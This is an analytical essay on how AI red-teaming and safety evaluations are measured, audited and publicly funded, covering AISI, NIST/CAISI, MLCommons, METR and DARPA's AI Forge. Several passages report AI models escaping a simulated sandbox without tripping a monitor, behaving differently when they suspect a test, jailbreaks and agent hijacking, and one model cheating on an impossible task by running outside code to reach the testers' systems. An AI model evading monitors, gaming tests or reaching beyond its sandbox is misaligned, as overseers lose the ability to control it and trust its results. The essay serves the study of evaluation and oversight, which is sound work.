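The way a test counts refusals can change the reported escape rate almost threefold. In tests that AISI published on 2 December 2026, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the results for the most weakly protected sandbox. A pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting refusals as failed escapes would reduce the figure to about 16%.

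Either figure could be useful. The higher one measures how well the model evades the monitor when it tries, and the lower one measures how often it tries and succeeds. But the 16% isn't comparable with the earlier models' 15%, which, like the higher figure, leaves out refusals.

### How the number of attempts changes the verdict

Unequal numbers of tries spoiled the comparison of chatbot attacks that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, and they can also make a single model look safe or unsafe. Suppose an attack works on 0.5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, like another roll of the dice. One attempt fails with probability 0.995, and n attempts all fail with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself n times. If p is the success rate of a single attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

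1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts in each test | Tests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If a regulator approved models that attackers broke in fewer than 5% of tests, this model would pass with ten attempts per test and fail with 100. Its developer could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.5% per attempt, while a critic could truthfully report that attackers almost always break it if they keep trying. The developer's figure is more relevant when someone asks once and gives up, but the critic's report is more relevant when the attacker is a patient criminal with an automated script.

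A test with no successful attempts needs the same care. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate might be zero, but a model with a rate of 0.5% would also produce no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time. A statistical rule of thumb is that n independent attempts without a success give 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A hundred failed attempts therefore rule out rates above roughly 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, checking one kind of harm at that level takes 500 hours, which explains why testers so often leave the judging to another AI model.

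Real attempts are not independent. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST centre that became CAISI later that year, reported on tests in which outsiders tried to hijack AI agents. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached almost 100% long before the 25th, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others. Attackers can also learn from their failures, which raises the rate. A standard therefore can't require only a single-attempt rate and leave readers to calculate the rate for repeated attempts with the formula. Testers have to make the repeated attempts and publish the success rate after, say, one, ten and 100 of them.

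### Anthropic's request for public money

In a June 2024 post on the challenges of red-teaming, Anthropic wrote that developers used different techniques to test for the same threat, and applied the same technique in different ways, which made it hard to compare the safety of their models objectively. It recommended funding NIST to develop technical standards and common practices. It also wanted governments to fund independent public bodies and non-profits that could test models with developers, and to encourage a market in professional red-teaming, with certification for firms that followed the shared standards.

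The request shows that a leading developer thought a standard was worth having and did not plan to produce one alone, but not that the industry couldn't afford one. The largest developers could have shared the cost through the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic stood to benefit from a taxpayer-funded standard. Credibility is a better reason to involve NIST, and the companies might not agree on a test that made one of them look worse.

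Part of the request concerned knowledge that companies lack. Judging whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon can require classified information, and a chatbot company can't simply hire people and give them access to it.

### What AISI built

AISI had released its main contribution, Inspect, a month before Anthropic's post. Inspect is free software for testing AI models. The tester defines the tasks, how the model works on them (including any tools it may use) and how to score the answers. The tester can also repeat each task and report either the average score or whether any attempt succeeded. Inspect keeps a detailed log of each run, so another team can check the scoring or repeat the test. This makes many of the choices in a test visible, but it does not ensure that they are good choices or that results from two teams using Inspect are comparable.

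Inspect has spread well beyond AISI. CAISI adapted a set of hijacking tests to run on it, Epoch AI uses it for benchmarks, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, replaced its own testing software with it. In May 2026 AISI agreed to work with Australia's institute on good evaluation practice, and in June it released more of the software behind its evaluations.

AISI contributed a testing tool that none of the companies under test owned and that paid engineers kept improving. Free testing software would have existed without the British government, since OpenAI had published some in 2023 and METR had built its own. But for a research group, adopting AISI's tool was cheaper than maintaining a private alternative. Public funding made a modest difference here, of the kind we would expect if testing tools are a public good.

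Companies have also contributed shared tools. For example, AISI built some of its tests for misbehaviour on Petri, a free auditing tool from Anthropic.

### What NIST and CAISI built

NIST tried a broader approach with ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, launched in May 2024. The pilot combined ordinary model testing, red-teaming, and trials in which people used an application much as they would at home. In one task, a chatbot had to discuss television series without revealing what happens in later episodes. Spoilers stood in for information that a system should protect, so NIST could invite people to attack the chatbot without risking that they would learn something dangerous.

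The design addresses a weakness of red-teaming, which is that a skilled attacker's success reveals little about what ordinary users will encounter. However, results on harmless secrets may not predict results on dangerous ones. A chatbot that withholds a plot twist may still reveal the details of a toxin, since developers train models to treat the two very differently. Before anyone relied on the substitute, NIST would need to show that models rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of secret.

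NIST has also written voluntary guidance. Its draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, covers using red teams to check whether safeguards would stop the kind of attacker a developer is worried about. A January 2026 draft from CAISI covers automated benchmarks, from choosing what to measure to reporting the results. Such documents cost little and can prevent basic mistakes, but a guide to automated benchmarks doesn't solve the harder problem of comparing two teams of human attackers.

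CAISI's own tests come closer to what a standard would require. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI chose the requests and ran the tests itself, which avoids much of the confusion of comparing results from developers who each test their own product. However, CAISI belongs to a government that openly wants American AI to win, so a Chinese customer might distrust its results as much as an American would distrust DeepSeek's. The best way to address that doubt is to publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

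Other public testing has helped developers without producing a standard. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another weakness, could let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company might have paid a commercial firm for this kind of help, so it is weaker evidence that public funding adds work industry would not have done than a shared method that no single company would fund.

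### Industry benchmarks and ISO

Private bodies have also produced safety benchmarks. MLCommons, a consortium that includes some of the companies it tests, published AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark tests chatbots with more than 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps the official test prompts secret from developers. An automated system judges the answers, and each chatbot receives a grade from poor to excellent. A chatbot earns the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the rules.

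This sets the harm, the number of attempts and the scoring in advance, which is more than most red-team reports do. But it represents attackers narrowly, because a fixed list of prompts cannot change tactics. MLCommons addressed part of this problem in October 2025 with an early version of a jailbreak benchmark. When it applied known jailbreaks to 39 text models, their safety scores fell by an average of nearly 20 percentage points. A model's grade on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to a determined attacker. The jailbreak benchmark is also limited, because it uses techniques that developers can learn to block.

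ISO works at a more general level. Its series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, reserves one part for red-teaming. Its better-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it handles risks. Anthropic obtained a certificate under that standard in January 2025. An auditor can award one without attacking a model, so the certificate is useful evidence of orderly management but doesn't show how well the model resists attack. ISO also works slowly while red-teaming methods change quickly, which is another reason to keep attack procedures and pass marks out of its documents.

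MLCommons, an industry consortium, was well able to assemble prompts and grade the answers, which weakens the claim that only a government can produce a shared safety test. It is much less able to judge attacks by specialists who have weeks to work, or to decide whether an answer about a pathogen would tell an expert anything new. Public money for red-teaming would add more by funding those judgments than by funding another list of prompts.

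### When a model suspects a test

A team could settle every element in the table and still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it matters most in alignment evaluations, which look for misbehaviour that nobody requested. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes these tests as "still nascent" and explains that they must establish whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity, whereas a capability test need only establish what it can do.

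AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the latest pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers cannot tell whether its good conduct is only for the test. AISI had the same problem earlier in the year, when neither of two Anthropic models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew it was a test.

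There isn't yet an agreed way to measure evaluation awareness. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found it in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted a transcript only if awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice, a stricter condition than AISI's. The two also used different tests. To correct the score, a reader needs to know how much the model's behaviour changed and in which direction, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either.

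*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, although testers mostly worry that models will behave better under observation. The gaps were largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

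Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to look for a cause. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the scores substantially in opposite directions. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would have respected in deployment. A standard that only required testers to report how often a model suspected a test would therefore miss much of the problem. It should also require them to run some tasks with different stated purposes and publish the change in the score.

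More realistic tests can help. AISI built coding tasks and asked models from 2025 to tell them from its own staff's real sessions, and the models did little better than chance. Newer models may well notice differences that those models missed, so any agency that pays for realistic tests should expect to replace them, just as collections of deepfakes have to be replaced.

Researchers also rely on models' written reasoning, where models often mention that they suspect a test, but this evidence is getting weaker. In AISI's tests, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. If a future model mentions evaluations less often, it may have become less suspicious, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it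 become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, discussed how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. AISI once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems, which triggered a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating and has estimated how many cases it misses by checking it against examples that people identified by hand. It therefore presents its counts of cheating as minimums. Other red teams could check their own graders in the same way with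 very little effort.

### What the auditors will measure

Audits are being promised and required before any of this is settled. The six signatories of the White House accord (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They are also to announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these voluntary pledges set no date for the auditors to finish. Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

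An AI auditor who starts in January will have to work with whatever minimum standards the company adopts for itself by the end of that month, whereas a financial auditor can apply rules that other people wrote. The White House statement gives one hint about the content of those standards, which is that the controls are meant to ensure that models do not get into digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor could turn that into a test much like AISI's sandbox exercise, but the result would still depend on how strong the sandbox was, how many attempts the auditor allowed and whether refusals counted.

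An auditor's easiest job would be checking procedures, such as whether a safety team exists, whether somebody red-teamed the model before release and whether managers read the results. This would catch a company that ignored its own rules, but not one that faithfully followed a bad test. A reader who saw "externally audited" might not notice the difference.

METR's recent work shows what a more demanding audit might involve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. Many of the claims are judgements such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. An outside reviewer has to judge whether each claim has enough evidence and whether the conclusion would still hold if one claim failed,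 which repeating a single test can't show.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. That matters more than the low estimate, because limited capability provides less protection with each new release.

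The review fell short of what the public would expect of an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a less confident company might have blocked a less favourable review.

Evaluators given deeper access could not always publish the evidence they saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word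 for the findings, much as they would otherwise have to take Anthropic's. METR had at least secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and any audit standard should include that right.

Outside review can be useful even without agreed measurements. METR (2026) had earlier found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case that its models posed little risk through automated research, and at the time expected Anthropic to revise the public version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also piloted an assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. Nvidia and SpaceX did not take part, so they may be less prepared for an outside audit.

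Comparing tests with real use is the part of an audit that public researchers would find hardest to do alone. Hsu and Arnesen could do it because they worked at OpenAI and had records of what its agents did for customers, whereas AISI could use only its own staff's sessions. A government might fund the method and the people to apply it, then require developers to let them run it on real records under confidentiality.

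Some of what auditors need requires no new science. Companies' contracts with auditors could require each report to state the testers' hours and access, the number of attempts, how refusals were treated, the grader's error rate and what the company had removed. Two auditors would still choose different attacks, and a model might still detect both tests, but readers could at least see whether a clean result came from ten attempts or 10,000.

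## How funders' priorities decide which problems get solved

Auditors can only use tests that somebody has developed, and researchers tend to develop what funders will pay for. A public programme therefore influences AI safety through the subjects it funds as well as the amount it spends.

### How a list becomes a field

The process usually begins when a funder publishes a list of problems it wants solved, and politicians often supply some of them. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) explains that members of Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, partly in response to lobbying. Officials can broaden these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on Zika, and the NIH invited proposals for countermeasures against a large group of dangerous microbes, including Zika.

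Researchers then adjust their proposals. Some take up a new subject, while others describe their existing work in the funder's terms. Those who win grants hire students, who learn the subject and may later teach it. Bainbridge (2025), in *Misinformation Research at the National Science Foundation*, gives the example of a $536,771 NSF award that supported Robert Garrett's research at Ohio State University on the internet and false political beliefs. Brian Weeks, then a graduate student there, wrote or co-wrote several of the papers that followed and now has a permanent post at the University of Michigan.

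Data and software accumulate too. AISI attracts outside researchers by publishing well-defined problems and offering grants. It has also released software environments for research on AI control, which make the next project on that subject cheaper. After a few years, a newcomer to a favoured subject finds ready-made tests and experienced colleagues. A neglected subject may be just as important, but it is harder to enter. Established scientists can also be an obstacle. Myers cites research showing that scientists from neighbouring fields move into a subject after the untimely death of someone who worked on it.

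### The cost of changing subject

Scientists can send the NIH their own ideas or answer a targeted call, which sets money aside for a subject the agency has chosen. Myers used 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

The first step was to measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. Myers used an algorithm that compares the subjects in two documents, here called a and b. In simplified form, it calculates:

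similarity = sum over all subjects of (λₐ × λ_b ÷ f)

For each subject, λₐ and λ_b depend on how often the two documents mention it, and f is how common the subject is across all documents. A shared subject that appears in one paper in 1,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as an equally prominent one that appears in one paper in ten. Two papers that mention the same rare virus are probably related, but two that mention "cells" may have little in common.

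Myers then modelled how each scientist decides whether to apply, weighing the money on offer and the likely number of rivals against how hard it would be to move into the topic, which increases with distance from their earlier work. The model has to include rivals because more money attracts more applicants, which reduces each one's chance of winning.

Shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took an estimated fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes Myers as calling a shift of this size "a qualitatively small difference". In Myers's example, a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could test a dengue vaccine in monkeys as a close next project, while working on a DNA vaccine against an HIV-like virus in monkeys would be about one standard deviation further away.

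The amount of money on offer affected whether scientists applied for funding much less than their familiarity with the topic did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a funding call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Persuading AI researchers to change topics may cost less than persuading biologists. Biologists often need pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas a researcher who studies chatbots can start testing attacks on them with the same computers. The NIH estimate is probably a better guide to laboratory research, such as studying what redesigned toxins do in a living cell. But specialised knowledge and personal preference also keep scientists on their current topics, and this is true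 in software too.

Targeted funding can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones, which might more than offset the extra cost. NIH officials use targeted calls partly to fill gaps that scientists leave when they choose their own subjects. Another reason, according to a former director of the US mental health institute, is that risky ideas may do badly when reviewers compare them with ordinary applications.

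For immature methods, this suggests that a funder should look for people whose work is already close to the problem, or pay for students who haven't yet specialised. It should also expect applicants to relabel existing work. Rewriting a proposal's first page is much easier than moving to a new subject, so when priorities change, the vocabulary of grant applications will probably change before the research does.

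### How AI Forge chose its problems

AI Forge pays American university teams to work on AI problems that matter to national security. DARPA and the NSF developed it with CAISI, and DARPA announced it on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes many of these problems as underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use.

The White House had chosen the broad subjects a year earlier, when its 2025 AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness (resistance to attack). While officials were preparing the plan, the Federation of American Scientists urged them to include AI assurance and security. This doesn't prove that the Federation's advice made the difference, but it shows why advocates care so much about planning documents, since a subject named in one can have a programme within a year or so.

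At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier developers and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped to agree on 15 detailed challenges, five in each of three areas. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for research teams, lists other government bodies among the participants but no universities or civil society groups. Universities mostly joined afterwards, to propose solutions.

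DARPA's claim that companies neglect these challenges is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work with documents at several levels of secrecy without leaking any. But interpretability was the second most common subject in the leading developers' safety papers, and any business that uses AI agents wants them to resist attack.

The developers' involvement could make the list better or worse. They know what they have already tried, so they can steer the government away from repeating it. They can also ask for public money for work they would otherwise have paid for. They will be able to use the results, because DARPA wants teams to release their work under open-source licences. DARPA also tells the developers that taking part will help them shape how others verify future AI systems, and a company with that influence may prefer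 tests that its own models will pass.

DARPA could check its claim by asking each developer, in confidence, how much it already spends on each challenge. If developers already spend a lot on several of the challenges, DARPA could replace those with others.

### Who can apply, and for how long

DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) describes planned projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a guide from GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. The cap included staff and overheads but not computing power or access to frontier models, which teams request separately. For a university, that access may be worth more than the cash.

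These are large grants for a year's work, but applicants must also consider their chance of winning. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request and expects to make several awards a year. If 100 universities applied for $1.5 million each and five won, an application would be worth $75,000 on average, before the cost of preparing it. Going by Myers's results, that amount is unlikely to persuade many researchers to change subject. AI Forge will probably attract teams that already study interpretability or attacks on AI, and help them most by providing models and computing power they couldn't otherwise use.

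The rules also limit who can apply. Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on a single challenge, so a university with strong groups in two areas has to choose between them. This gives smaller universities a better chance but probably leaves out some good second proposals from larger ones. Principal investigators and their co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, but barring them from leading projects makes any shortage of experts worse.

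A year is also too short to train a doctoral student. Project budgets can cover students' pay and tuition, but a student who starts a thesis on one of these challenges will need other funding to finish it. DARPA plans to revise its list of challenges every six months. This keeps the programme up to date with AI, but a university that hires a professor to work on one challenge can't be sure it will still be on the list when the professor arrives.

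### What a national-security list includes

AI Forge gives red-teaming serious attention. One challenge is to turn red-team findings into standardised, repeatable evaluations, with common measures of how a system performs when attackers adapt. Another is to develop tests that reliably predict what an AI agent will do in use, including agents that might recognise a test and game it. Red-teaming is immature because it lacks these evaluations and tests, and hospitals and banks would benefit from them as much as armies.

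The military purpose affects how DARPA frames the questions. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false information. DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", so it asks how to protect such systems rather than whether to use them. That is reasonable for a defence agency, but a civilian regulator might want someone to study the case for leaving continual learning off.

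None of the 15 challenges is about synthesis screening or content detection. One is about improving records of AI "provenance", but these would track the components of an AI system, such as its code and training data, and would not help anyone tell whether a photograph was real.

Officials could again have justified funding both omitted subjects on national security grounds. DARPA itself spent years on detecting doctored images because false ones could mislead the armed forces, and IARPA paid for screening research to help detect biological attacks. But officials worked from the three areas in the AI Action Plan, and neither subject fitted easily into them.

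Some people who work on alignment see the military connection as an advantage. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the programme's work a crucial step towards getting alignment research used in government and military systems. Failures in those systems could be among the most harmful, so a method that never reached them would leave a serious gap.

DARPA's second list has nine challenges in four areas. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the challenges' titles. AI assurance is the new area, but its two challenges are similar to ones on the first list. One is to verify scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise, which closely resembles an earlier challenge under interpretability. The other concerns justified trust in a system as conditions change, and overlaps with an earlier challenge under AI control.

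The clearest addition is a challenge on controlling AI that does research and runs experiments by itself. Poisoned training data and groups of interacting agents each had a challenge on the first list. Neither appears in the new titles, though broader headings on adapting to adversaries and recovering from attack may cover them. Synthesis screening and content detection are still missing from the titles.

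### The NSF's retreat from misinformation research

A year before AI Forge began, the NSF showed how a funder can shrink a field. President Trump signed an order on federal censorship on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April the NSF announced in *Updates on priorities* (2025) that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech by promoting "a preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate".

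Taken literally, the policy doesn't cover a tool that only judges whether AI made a video. But the NSF ended roughly 430 grants that month, worth about $328 million, and they included work on deepfake detection, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Many of the others aimed to widen access to science education. DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, gave figures of 402 grants and $233 million.

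The NSF published its own list of 1,752 cancelled grants in late May, without giving the reason for each. Bainbridge searched the agency's grant database and found 314 grants, past and current, whose abstracts contained "misinformation" or "disinformation". The NSF had cancelled 68 of them, and most of the rest had already finished.

The number of cancelled grants that concerned content detection is still unknown, and 68 is a poor estimate of it. Many misinformation grants, like Garrett's, were about why people believe false claims, and a grant for a deepfake detector might not use the word "misinformation" at all. A better count would require searching all the cancelled grants for terms such as "deepfake", "synthetic media" and "image forensics", then reading the matching abstracts.

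The official list is also an unreliable starting point. It included more than 90 grants that had already passed their end dates when the NSF terminated them, according to Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled research. In June 2025 a court order led the NSF to restore 114 awards. Grant Witness' *New NSF terminations* (2026) reports that the NSF had not updated its public list since that month, and that more recent suspensions at the University of California, Berkeley, do not appear in public grant records. Two of the 18 grants suspended there were ones the NSF had terminated in 2025 and a court had restored.

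### What a cancelled grant leaves behind

Ending a grant early wastes some of what the public has already paid for. A half-finished collection of labelled fakes may be of little use, and a student may have to change subject or leave. The awards the court restored kept their original end dates, so researchers who had lost months had to apply for more time. The NSF published instructions for projects whose leader had since moved to another institution.

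The effect may be larger on people who never lost a grant. Some researchers who lost funding told Bainbridge they had received no explanation, and the NSF does not accept appeals. It can return a proposal that doesn't fit its priorities without completing the review, even after experts have assessed it. The agency says it has no list of forbidden words, but scientists who don't know which grants broke the rules, or why, have good reason to avoid topics that might break them.

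Some detection researchers will respond by presenting the same detector as protection against bank fraud, which is less candid but leaves the research unchanged. Others will move to a safer subject. If switching is anywhere near as hard for them as for the biologists Myers studied, they won't return quickly when the policy changes.

In the NSF's defence, every public funder has to choose, and an elected government is entitled to different priorities from its predecessor's. The NSF has always worked within policies set by Congress and the administration. That is a good argument for changing what it funds next, but a weaker one for stopping work halfway through, since reviewers had approved the cancelled grants under priorities that were equally legitimate at the time. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) makes the same distinction,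 describing the cancellation of continuing research as a further step.

The episode also weakens the common argument that public funders are more patient than private ones. A government may drop a subject after an election, just as a company may when its products change. Supporters of public funding for content detection could reduce that risk by spreading the funding across several agencies or by writing a narrow purpose into law, such as measuring detectors' error rates.

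### What the lists share and leave out

AISI's research agenda is useful to compare with AI Forge because it also comes from a government body that is concerned with security and in close contact with the leading developers.

| Problem | AI Forge | AISI's published agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Making test results predict behaviour in use | Yes | Yes |
| Resisting deliberate attack | Yes | Yes |
| AI control | Yes | Yes |
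| Interpretability | A whole area | Part of other work |
| Fraud and other crime committed with AI | No | Yes |
| Manipulation of users and emotional dependence on chatbots | No | Yes |
| Effects on jobs and markets | No | Yes |
| Synthesis screening | No | No |
| Content detection | No | Only the effects of such content |
| Bias against social groups | No | No |

AISI and DARPA agree most on problems that come with highly capable AI, such as whether people can control it and whether tests of it are meaningful. Large philanthropists have similar priorities. This agreement may reflect good judgement about what matters most, but these funders did not reach it independently. AISI recruits from the leading AI companies and consults them, and eight of those companies helped write DARPA's list of priorities.

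Funders can also use the same term for different research. AISI treats alignment separately from AI control, which is meant to keep people safe if alignment fails. DARPA uses "AI control" for building systems that reliably carry out human intentions, which includes work that AISI would call alignment. A total of government spending on "control" would therefore combine different kinds of research.

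AISI's broader list comes partly from its contacts across government. It works with the Home Office and police on crime, and plans to test whether models can produce fake audio, images or video for impersonation scams. These tests would measure how much a model helps fraudsters, but they wouldn't give banks a tool for detecting the fakes. AISI is also exploring ways to combat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

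A topic missing from these lists may still be funded. Other parts of the British government are working on deepfake detection, and NIST tests detectors and has new duties in DNA screening. AISI keeps the details of its biological and chemical research out of the published agenda, so it may be doing more on synthesis screening than outsiders can see.

These omissions still affect what researchers choose to study, because a doctoral student choosing a subject will read a published agenda and is unlikely to know about a project inside the Home Office. Red-teaming appears in both programmes and in the largest philanthropists' plans, so it will probably attract new people whatever any single funder does. Funders don't invite work on content detection as prominently, and after 2025 an American student has a reason to think the subject risky.

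### Did the new names change the research?

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the research agenda it published under the new name extends well beyond hacking, weapons and crime. The agenda includes research on keeping AI systems honest even if they become far more intelligent than people, and on the emotional bonds that users form with chatbots. It also includes research on how society copes with widespread AI, which it describes as a new activity for 2025.

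Bias is the most obvious omission from AISI's agenda. But the agenda doesn't show how many people work on each subject, so AISI could have kept alignment on it while moving staff to cybersecurity. Staff numbers and computing budgets for each team, before and after February 2025, would be much better evidence of its priorities. AISI's later work on alignment grants and on models that escape from test environments suggests that it didn't abandon those subjects.

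The American institute has changed its name twice, but much of its technical work has continued. In 2025 it dropped the word "safety" and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Before the first change it was testing whether outsiders could hijack AI agents, and afterwards it found security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents. Through AI Forge it now helps to direct research on AI control, which is also a safety topic.

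The centre's most visible new activity is testing Chinese models against American ones, as it did with DeepSeek's in September 2025. Even this probably did not result from the centre's change of name, because leaders of the House committee on competition with China had asked for closer study of Chinese AI that May, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute.

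## Can public programmes keep up with frontier AI?

Publicly funded researchers can work on the right problems and still be of little use if there are too few of them or if their results come too late to apply to current AI. Critics of public funding expect both, and add that governments change their plans too often for scientists to rely on them. American and British budgets for 2026 and 2027 support some of these criticisms more than others.

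### How much the United States spends

A sum discussed in an American budget debate can be several steps from reaching a laboratory. The president requests money for each agency. Congress may pass a law authorising a programme to receive up to a certain amount, but the programme gets nothing until Congress also passes an appropriation, the law that provides the money. The figures for NIST and for CAISI, its AI testing centre, are at very different stages of this process.

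| Amount | For | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least $55m in fiscal 2026 | NIST's AI research and measurement | Enacted |
| Up to $10m of that | CAISI | Enacted |
| $28m in fiscal 2027 | CAISI | Requested by the president |
| $20m a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | CAISI | In an authorisation bill that a House committee has approved |
| $100m a year | CAISI | Amendment that its sponsor withdrew |
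| $729.2m in fiscal 2027 | NIST's laboratories | Requested by the president |
| $725.4m in fiscal 2027 | NIST's laboratories | In a House committee's appropriations bill |

Congress passed the 2026 appropriation by large majorities, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. It cut the budget for NIST's own laboratories from $857.2 million to $843.9 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), even though NIST's research account grew by $392 million. Members of Congress had put $405.3 million, more than the whole increase, into local projects they chose themselves.

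For 2027 the president wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million and cut funding for NIST's laboratories by $114.7 million. If the laboratory total includes CAISI, as it appears to in NIST's figures, the rest of the laboratories would lose nearly $132 million, or 16%. Other parts of NIST have done most of the agency's work on DNA screening and deepfake detection, so even with a bigger CAISI, NIST could have fewer people to verify screening software before the October 2027 deadline. NIST plans to protect its investments in biotechnology, which may limit the damage.

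Only part of the extra $17 million would pay for safety research. CAISI would test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological dangers and study Chinese models, but it would also have to speed up American innovation and encourage other countries to adopt American AI.

In April 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the business software company Workday and a software trade association. Companies that would use NIST's tests evidently value them, though they were asking taxpayers to pay for them. Less than four weeks later, the committee sent its spending bill to the House. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president had requested. The House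 Appropriations Committee Democrats said this was a cut of $119 million from 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November. According to the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, compared with the president's request for $854 million.

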